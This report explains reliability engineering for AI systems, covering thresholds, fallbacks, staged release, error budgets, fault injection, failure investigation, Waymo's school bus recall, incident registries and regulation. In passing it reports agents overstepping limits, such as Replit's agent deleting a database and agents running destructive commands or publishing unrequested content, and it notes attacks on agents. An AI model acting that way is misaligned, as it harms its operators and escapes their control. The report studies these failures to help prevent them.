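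The program that cut the quota worked as designed, but the usage figure was wrong, so a careful FMEA might also have found this problem. STPA's advantage is that it makes the team examine the feedback as closely as the decision. Google's engineers say they had paid a lot of attention to how quotas were calculated but understood the feedback less well. They report that they have since used STPA to find hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused outages, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. They don't compare these results with what another method would have found for the same effort.

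In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a product that generates images from text. They interviewed 8 industry experts, held workshops with 15 artists, then analysed how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with others, and how artists use it. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Both methods revealed social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to. The team could use them without detailed knowledge of the model. The study was an illustration and doesn't show how many of the predicted problems would occur.

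In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA to study how doctors work with diagnostic AI. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 ways they could arise. In one, the system gives a technically correct explanation that doesn't match how the doctor thinks about the case, and the doctor misreads it. The analysis also covers doctors who accept the system's advice too readily or ignore it.

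Some of Hagiwara and colleagues' safety rules only restate the problem, such as the rule that a clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. Their design proposals are more useful, and include showing the system's confidence and warning the doctor when different methods of explaining a diagnosis disagree. In a trial on 40 skin images, two methods that highlight the important parts of an image marked areas that overlapped by only 13% on average. A warning based on that measure could appear so often that doctors would stop reading it. Hagiwara and colleagues have not yet tested the design with clinicians.

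### Choosing a confidence threshold

The insurer's system abstains and refers a claim to staff when its confidence is below 0.90. A higher threshold avoids more of the system's errors but gives staff more work. The table assumes 10,000 claims a month and staff who get 5% of referred claims wrong.

| Threshold | Claims referred | System's errors | Staff's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
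| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 10 errors, because the system then refers another 400 claims to staff, who get 20 of them wrong, while the system would have got 10 wrong. Referring a claim reduces errors only if staff are more likely than the system to get that kind of claim right.

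Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents five more errors, but staff have to decide 300 more claims, which takes 75 hours at 15 minutes each. Spending 15 hours to prevent one error is probably worthwhile for cancer treatment and too much for cracked phones, so the insurer should set different thresholds for different kinds of claim.

All of this depends on confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Even here, ten errors have a confidence above 0.99, so they pass every threshold in the table.

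### Limiting what a mistake can cost

When the model is unavailable, a simpler fallback system can do part of its work. At the insurer, the fallback could use a short list of fixed rules to pay complete claims under £200 and hold the rest. It shouldn't depend on the same server or database as the main system, or both may fail together. Pan and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system from calling a tool that keeps failing. For instance, after five failed payments in a minute, the agent would stop trying and put claims in a queue.

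Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do while it is running. An agent that handles phone claims does not need access to medical files. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, and having separate software check each action against the agent's permissions. Written instructions alone are a weak control, and they did not stop Replit's agent from deleting a database.

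The insurer might also require a person's approval for payments above £5,000. A single mistaken payment made without approval could then cost at most £5,000, but a repeating fault could make 200 such payments in an afternoon and cost £1 million, so the agent also needs a daily limit. Lowering the approval limit to £50 would give staff thousands of requests a month, and they would soon approve most of them without reading them.

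Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The insurer can mark a record as deleted and keep it for 90 days, or hold large payments overnight. Google's quota change was reversible for weeks, but that didn't help because nobody knew about it. Delays can also do harm, since a customer with a flooded kitchen may need the money today.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal that AI agents should deal with software failures first and call a person only when they can't find a solution. Hochstein expects agents to fix many failures, but he worries that in a complex failure they will make the situation worse before anyone joins in. People would then have to untangle the original fault and the failed repairs together. He predicts this without giving a case in which it has happened. Still, the insurer could reduce the risk at little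 expense by allowing agents only a few reversible repairs and calling a person as soon as one fails.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new version might decide 1% of claims, then 10%, then half, then all. Suppose the new version gets 5% of claims wrong, compared with 1% for the old one, and complaints take 14 days to arrive. The insurer receives about 4,600 claims in that time. The new version would make about 184 extra wrong decisions if it decided all of them, and about 18 if it decided 10%.

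Releasing the system in stages limits harm because errors take time to discover, so each stage has to last until the insurer has received the slowest evidence it intends to use. A one-day stage will reveal crashes but hardly any wrongful refusals. The claims in each stage should also be chosen at random. If staff start with the simplest claims because that feels safer, they won't learn how the system handles harder ones, such as flood claims.

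Rollback means returning to the previous version. The insurer has to restore the old model together with the prompt, settings, documents and software that worked with it. Google once recovered slowly because its models and the program that served them didn't match. A rollback can also be incomplete, leaving part of a service running the faulty version. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) at MIT use STPA to examine such a case.

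Even a complete rollback does not change past decisions, so the insurer needs a record of which version decided each claim. Staff can then find and recheck the claims that the faulty version handled. The insurer should also practise the rollback before an incident to make sure the old model still loads.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering is an approach to running online services that Google developed. A team sets a service-level objective, which is a target such as deciding 99% of claims correctly. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows:

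10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100 wrong decisions a month.

While some of the error budget remains, the team can keep releasing new features. Once it runs out, the team stops and works on reliability. A speaker on the Google SRE Prodcast says the budget is meant to balance reliability with improvement, since a team could make a service reliable by accepting no more changes, but the service would never improve. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* adds that a company can use an error budget without a separate reliability team.

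If the error rate rises to 5%, the insurer uses up a month's error budget in six days, so an alarm based on how fast the budget is being used gives a much earlier warning than a count at the end of the month.

The target needs some margin. The insurer's system normally gets 1% of claims wrong, so with a 99% target it would exceed its error budget in nearly half of all months by chance. A 98.5% target allows 150 errors a month, a number the system would almost never reach by chance. If 150 wrong decisions a month are unacceptable, the insurer has to improve the system, because a stricter target wouldn't reduce the number of errors.

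Error budgets work best for availability, which is easy to measure. A server's records show whether each request received a reply, and a target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The correctness of decisions is much harder to measure, because someone has to work out what each decision should have been. If staff recheck 200 claims and find two errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That means between 12 and 357 wrong decisions against a budget of 100, so the insurer can't tell whether it has any budget left.

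A wrong decision made in March may also go uncounted until an appeal succeeds in June. In the meantime, the team may have kept releasing new versions because it thought it was within its error budget. The budget also counts a small underpayment and a wrongly refused cancer claim as one error each, although they differ in importance. The insurer would do better to set monthly budgets for failures it can count promptly, such as late replies and failed payments, and to judge correctness every quarter from a larger audit.

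Some failures should have no error budget. Google engineers writing for USENIX say their products now have losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data. They rely on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and design to prevent these losses, because failures can be counted only after the harm has happened.

### Deliberate fault injection

Backup arrangements often go unused for months, so nobody knows whether they still work. Engineers can test them with fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the main reason for doing this: many faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing for engineers to wait for them. Netflix made the practice, which engineers call chaos engineering, well known with the Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in its live systems (*ReliabilityBench*,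 2026).

AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, does this for AI agents. It intercepts the replies that an agent receives from its language model and alters some of them, without any change to the agent's own code. There are six basic faults:

- server errors and time-outs
- empty replies and replies cut off at 30% of their length
- garbled characters and replies in the wrong format

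Each of the six faults can affect either the text of a reply or its instructions to a tool. It can occur once, in every reply, in 30% of replies at random, or in the first three replies. This gives 48 settings (6 × 2 × 4), and another 17 combine faults or place them at particular points.

The researchers tested five agent systems with four language models. The table shows the average percentage-point drop in success rate across the fault settings on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

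| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (planner, coder and debugger in a fixed sequence) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents debate the answer) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (one agent writes code and another runs it, repeatedly) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (several agents revise the work together) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

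MapCoder did by far the worst with every model, probably because a later stage in a fixed sequence has little chance to correct an earlier one. The ranking of the other systems varied. Figures on the project's website show that EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other three models, although the site describes the ranking as identical for all four. The evidence therefore supports avoiding long, unchecked sequences, but doesn't show which of the other designs is best.

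The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points. It was tested only on SWE-bench Pro, which is much harder, and a system that solves few problems can't lose many points.

Replies that had been cut short did the most damage. They could look complete and pass to the next stage, and according to the AgentChaos package page, existing diagnostic methods identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time. More obvious faults did less harm. Agents usually noticed a server error and tried again, and garbled characters lowered success by less than 7 points.

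*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with faults in the tools that agents use. Across five configurations, agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. Each configuration had just ten tests per type of fault, so the difference between the two groups is more trustworthy than any single score.

These experiments don't predict how often agents will fail in use, because the researchers chose how often faults occurred. If a fault that lowers success by 49 points affects one task in 1,000, the overall success rate falls by only about 0.05 points. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mixture of faults on incidents in 1,774 public software projects to make it more realistic. Because people report some faults more often than others, the paper treats its results as a stress test that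 can't certify an agent as safe. Its subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", so the insurer shouldn't expect a larger model to solve the problem.

*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends running such experiments at least monthly and deciding beforehand which fallback should start, how much worse the service may get, and how quickly it should recover. The insurer could begin with stored claims and a payment system that moves no real money. It might cut off a flood report after the first third and see whether the agent refers the claim or decides it from the incomplete report. If the agent decides it, a simple fix is to require every report to end with a fixed closing line and to refer any claim whose report lacks that line.

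## Investigating failures and checking that repairs work

A fallback or a rollback limits the harm from a failure, but the fault behind it is still there. Reliability engineers remove faults with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which Pan and colleagues recommend for AI. It works as a loop:

1. Record each failure, with the version and settings of the system at the time.
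2. Classify it by kind and severity, so that repeated failures show up as a group.
3. Find the causes.
4. Repair the system. For AI this could mean retraining the model, revising its instructions or narrowing an agent's permissions.
5. Test the repair on the cases that failed and on cases that worked before.
6. Compare the failure rate in use before and after the repair. If the failures continue, go back to step 3.

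The last step is easy to skip, because the repair has passed its tests and people have moved on to other work.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its robotaxis' behavior around school buses, is a good guide to what a failure record should contain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, asked for the exact software version in each incident, how Waymo had learned of it, whether the car had requested help from remote staff, and all causal and contributing factors. It also asked for the date and reason for every related design change, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which measures exposure. For double payments at the insurer, the best measure of exposure might be the number of payment requests that timed out, since only those lead the agent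 to pay again.

A drop in the failure rate after a repair may be due to chance. Suppose the insurer's agent made 12 double payments in the 10,000 claims before a repair and 5 in the 10,000 after it. If the repair had done nothing, each of the 17 would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and a result at least this good would occur 7% of the time. The insurer should be even more doubtful if it made the repair in response to an unusually bad month, since the next month would probably have been better anyway.

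A run without failures is easier to interpret. By the 3 ÷ p rule, 2,500 consecutive claims without a double payment would rule out the old rate of 0.12% with 95% confidence.

### What a postmortem should contain

A postmortem of the double payments should cover:

- the effect, such as 12 customers receiving £9,400 too much, and the number of claims in that period
- a timeline that shows when the fault entered the system, when it first caused a failure, when someone noticed and when the failures stopped
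- the conditions that combined to cause the failures
- the checks that missed the fault, and why they missed it
- anything that limited the harm
- the repairs, each with a person responsible, a date and a test that would show whether it worked

The timeline of a failure often reveals repairs other than fixing the original fault. If the first double payment happened on 3 March and nobody noticed until 14 April, a daily search for duplicates would have prevented most of the loss.

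Investigators should also separate what they know from what they suspect, as Anthropic did when it could not confirm that the compiler fault had affected Sonnet 4. This is harder when an agent was involved because, as Hochstein points out, engineers know how to reason about what a colleague would do, but an agent may pursue its goal in a way no person would. A log of the agent's actions is therefore better evidence than a guess about what it was "trying to do".

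### Why a single root cause misleads

Few failures have only one cause, though many postmortem forms have a single box for the root cause. The double payments happened because the payment system could take 30 seconds to reply, the agent tried again after 20, and the payment system accepted the same reference number twice. If any one of these had not been true, nobody would have received two payments.

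If the insurer writes "time limit too short" in the box, it will probably raise the limit to 40 seconds. The next time the payment system takes 45 seconds, customers will get two payments again. Rejecting repeated reference numbers would prevent double payments however long the delay, but the insurer could easily miss this repair once it has settled on the time limit as the cause.

"Human error" is often an even less useful answer. If someone typed a threshold of 0.09 instead of 0.90, the typo is a real cause, and correcting it is the right first repair. But people will always mistype numbers occasionally, so the insurer also needs to ask why the system accepted a threshold that sent hardly any claims to staff.

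An investigation can also go too far and list 30 contributing factors without indicating which ones matter. Investigators can choose which ones to address by asking how many other failures each repair would prevent.

### Reliability growth

If repairs work, failures should become less frequent as the system is used. A common model of this reliability growth is

N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected total number of failures after t units of exposure. λ is the expected number in the first unit, and β describes the trend. If β is below 1, the failure rate is falling, so the system is becoming more reliable. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, it is rising.

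Suppose a new payment agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 payments and 50 in the next 10,000. The total has gone from 100 to 150 while exposure has doubled, so

β = ln(150 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(20,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.585.

With β = 0.585, each doubling of the number of payments multiplies total mistakes by 1.5, so the model predicts 225 mistakes by 40,000 payments. The current failure rate is β × N(t) ÷ t = 0.585 × 150 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.44%. The average so far is 0.75%, which overstates the agent's current failure rate.

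A curve with two adjustable numbers will fit any two points, so a real analysis would use the timing of every failure. The prediction also assumes that improvement continues smoothly, but one bad release can end that improvement. Even the past improvement suggested by a β below 1 may not be real, because the failure count also grows more slowly if staff get tired of reporting failures.

Measuring exposure in payments instead of months can reverse the result. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 payments in its first month and 150 in 20,000 payments in its second. The total rises from 100 to 250. If t is in months, β = ln(2.5) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 1.32, and the agent seems to be getting worse. If t is in payments, β = ln(2.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.83, and it is getting better.

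### Disengagements in California

Pan and colleagues looked for reliability growth in records from self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies reported 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. The researchers estimated how much each company's disengagement rate per mile changed from month to month. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from their results.

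| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements, nearly four times as many as Zoox, but it had driven about 2.7 million miles, compared with about 98,000 for Zoox. Per mile, Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate of the four companies and Zoox the highest.

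Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling, by about 2% a month. Under the usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, the standard error of this trend was 0.011. That gives an interval of −4.2% to +0.1% a month, which is fairly good evidence of improvement. However, the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was 2.03 times what the Poisson model predicts. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 raises it to 0.016 and gives the wider interval in the table. The decline could easily be chance, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring and not to report progress. For Cruise and Pony AI, the evidence of improvement remained after the same correction.

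The correction doesn't explain where the extra variation came from. Waymo may have changed its routes or the mix of cars in its fleet. The result also doesn't prove that Waymo's cars had stopped improving. An earlier study of individual vehicles, which Pan and colleagues cite, found that some manufacturers' vehicles became more reliable. Zoox had driven too few miles for a clear result.

A disengagement is also a weak measure of danger. It usually depends on a test driver's decision to take over, and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no test driver. A nervous driver can raise the count by taking over at every difficult junction, and a car passing too close to a cyclist goes uncounted if the driver doesn't react. A company could lower its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more serious.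 The data are historical, so they don't show how these companies' cars perform now.

### Waymo's recall over stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 one of Waymo's driverless cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Texas and other US states require drivers to stay stopped while a bus shows these signals, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own account of the fault and the repair. Together with later documents, it gives this sequence:

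| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new software, which reaches cars widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
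| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's software had long included features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus. The older feature had been harmless in this situation until the predictions changed. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating an increase in such events.

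The fix stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus, and improved other aspects of how the cars behave near school buses. Waymo tested the fix, then released it in stages. Because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, the recall required no garage visits. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and said there had been no collisions.

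NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for its investigation. A week after the fix had reached every car, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a software fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She noted that Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off.

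The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes one in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The report also mentions another incident two days later.

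From the roadside, this violation looks like the earlier ones, but it had a different cause. A fix that keeps the car stopped for a school bus doesn't help if a remote worker tells the car that the bus isn't signalling. NHTSA had seen that remote assistance might matter. In its December letter, it first asked how remote staff decided whether a car could proceed.

Some of the violations before the recall may have had other causes too. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any took place between May and mid-August, they came before the release that Waymo blamed.

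In November 2026 NHTSA opened its query into 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was fully deployed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet that read the filing, adds in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential. It also stresses that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

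The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. If there were two incidents a week for the nine weeks before the fix was complete, and one every two weeks for the next 50, there would be 18 before and 25 after, even though the rate had fallen by 75%. School holidays and changes in the size of the fleet also complicate the comparison. NHTSA requested the number of encounters with stopped buses, which would largely settle whether the fix helped, but that number isn't public.

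Waymo's statement about citations is also weak evidence. Schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car can break the law without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case. The counts from the time of the recall also differ, with 12 citations in Waymo's filing and 19 incidents in the school district's letter.

Waymo repaired a real fault, but the repair was not enough to stop its cars from passing school buses. It is still unknown whether any of the original fault remained. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement from the company's safety chief that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is true, it may be weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, which they meet on only a small share of trips.

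Waymo handled a later problem, with construction zones, more cautiously. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and resuming freeway service on 25 June. A similar restriction at school pick-up times would have prevented the January violation whatever its cause, and would have reduced rides for only a few hours at busy times of day.

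### What incident databases can show

An organisation can also learn from failures elsewhere. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records of events that involved AI agents or similar systems and became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers found 602 candidates across 17 kinds of source, then merged the duplicates. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation, and shows whether anyone suffered real harm or a researcher only demonstrated that harm was possible.

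| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker include agents that ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish. They are useful for planning tests. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involve an attacker. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a database during routine work. The insurer could add any relevant failures from the 92 records to its own failure mode analysis.

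The registry isn't suitable for comparing risks. Overall, 38% of its records involve real harm, but that share depends mainly on how many demonstrations and reported weaknesses the registry contains, so it isn't the probability that an agent will cause harm. Among records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the share is 24%, or 31% without the records from one research website.

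In the same group, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. But most of the assistant records are weaknesses and demonstrations that researchers reported before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full set of records to a common mix of sources, the shares were 45% and 42%. They caution that some of the groups are too small for a reliable adjustment, but the original gap clearly can't be attributed to autonomy alone.

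The registry doesn't record how much each AI system is used, so its counts alone can't be used to compare failure rates. Suppose it held 20 failures by one company's agent and 5 by another's. If the first agent had completed 10 million tasks and the second 100,000, the second would have 25 times as many reported failures per task. Failures that never became public would be missing from both counts. NASA has the same difficulty with its collection of voluntary aviation reports, and states that they can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur.

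The registry also has weaknesses. The second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so their judgments were not independent. The researchers searched in English. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. The registry's scope is also narrower than its name might suggest, because it excludes conventional models that determine eligibility, such as the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

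Other databases cover more kinds of AI but record less about how agents fail. The AI Incident Database groups public reports by incident, and the OECD's monitor draws on news coverage and includes hazards as well as incidents. AIAAIC also includes controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to records from the AI Incident Database, so finding the same event in both is not independent confirmation.

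Companies' own reports can give more detail about a single failure. In 2026, several laboratories published reports on test agents that had reached real systems. Legal duties to report serious incidents may reveal more failures, but a higher count won't give a failure rate. Pan and colleagues call for a shared collection of field records that links each failure to the system's version, its operating conditions and the amount of use. Companies may resist because the amount of use is commercially sensitive and published failure rates would make companies easy to compare. An insurer that buys an agent could require these records in the contract.

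## Laws and standards that require repeated review

Companies chose to carry out most of the reviews described so far. Laws now require some reviews of AI systems, and official guidance and voluntary standards recommend others. Six of these schemes work as follows:

| Scheme | Who reviews | How often | Who sees the result | What follows if there is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Throughout the system's life, at no fixed interval | Regulators, on request or after a serious incident | The provider has to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system |
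| US change control plans for medical devices | The manufacturer, using tests approved in advance | At every planned change | The manufacturer, and inspectors who ask for its records | The manufacturer can't release the change under the plan |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Experts who are independent enough to be objective | Depends on the model | The bank's managers and its examiners | The bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model |
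| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | No stated interval | A committee of the company's board | The committee makes sure the company fixes it |
| New York City's hiring law | An independent auditor | At least once a year | The public, in summary | The law doesn't require a repair |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company and an outside certifier | Usually a visit each year | The company, while customers see only the certificate | The company corrects the fault or risks losing its certificate |

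### The EU AI Act

The main review duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems classed as high-risk, including AI used for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. A model that decides insurance claims for burst pipes probably would not be classed as high-risk, although wrongly refusing a claim can harm a family more than charging a slightly high premium.

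Five articles of the Act matter most for reliability:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for the system's whole life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, act on them, and update its analysis with data from actual use. Before release it has to test the system against thresholds it set beforehand.
- Article 10 covers the data for training and testing. The provider has to document where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it, and to look for gaps and bias. The data must be representative enough for the purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.
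- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider has to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider also has to limit feedback loops.
- Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring after release, under which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national regulator within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

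None of these articles sets a maximum error rate. The provider chooses its own thresholds, and for most of the listed uses it also assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. A company that allows 5% errors and stays below that may have complied even if a competitor's system gets only 1% wrong. Regulators have to examine the system first, but they can then dispute whether 5% was appropriate and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

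Regulators won't learn of most ordinary faults from incident reports, which cover only serious incidents. These are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a system's error rate drifts from 1% to 2%, that may not count, and the only record would then be in the provider's own monitoring.

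Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the regulator before investigating in a way that alters the system and could spoil a later search for causes. A provider that wants to roll back to the old version quickly should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty one, with its settings and logs.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Stand-alone systems would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards meant to give words like "appropriate" a practical meaning were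 late.

If a private company's system is on the market before the relevant date, the company has to comply only after it significantly changes the system's design. This gives companies a reason not to rebuild an ageing model that may need it.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make reviews easier, because a company can't compare its error rates for two ethnic groups unless it is allowed to know who belongs to each.

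### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a medical device again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This can discourage manufacturers from improving AI devices, because retraining a model on better data may take a week and a new review may take months. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to use a predetermined change control plan instead. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

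The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. For an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, they might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining on images from two new makes of scanner |
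| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | 400 new X-rays of collapsed lungs, kept away from the developers, and a minimum score |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Better results on new scanners might come with worse results on old ones |

Suppose the plan requires the manufacturer to show with a 95% confidence interval that the program detects more than 88% of collapsed lungs. The retrained version finds 368 of the 400, or 92%. The standard error is

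√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

so the interval runs from about 89.3% to 94.7%, and the new version passes. If it had found 92 of only 100, the interval would start at about 86.7% and the version would fail. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms.

A version that fails is not used. A change outside the plan, such as using the program on children when the FDA authorised it only for adults, needs a new application. The GPT-4o update shows why a plan has to cover the combined effects of changes.

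The FDA checks the plan once and does not normally check each update before release, so a weakness in the approved test can affect every later version. If the 400 X-rays all come from one hospital, for example, ten successive updates could pass and still perform badly at other hospitals. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, but they can report a missed diagnosis only if somebody realises the program missed it.

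Recalls give some evidence of how often authorised devices are faulty. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (6.3%). The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that tests before release missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

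The 6.3% is not a failure rate, because some recalls concern parts of a device unrelated to AI and newer devices have had less time to be recalled. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, or more hospitals may use them. The study did not measure how much each device was used, so it cannot separate these explanations. The study also does not show whether devices with change control plans do better than those without.

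### Model-risk guidance for US banks

Banks used statistical models to make important decisions long before current AI systems existed, and their regulators developed the most detailed account of what an independent reviewer needs. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its main idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

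Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in whether a model passes, and a bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They should understand both the business and the mathematics. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers, and their managers need enough standing to get problems fixed. A bank can show this influence by pointing to models it changed because of a validation.

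People who use a model can offer useful criticism, but the 2011 guidance warned against relying on it because users rarely question results that benefit them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans will complain about a model that refuses good customers, but probably not about one that approves bad ones.

Under the guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate it again after a material change. If a validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. The guidance also recommended studying overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output. A model probably needs rebuilding if staff override it often or if their overrides consistently improve its results. An insurer could apply the same test to the decisions its staff reverse.

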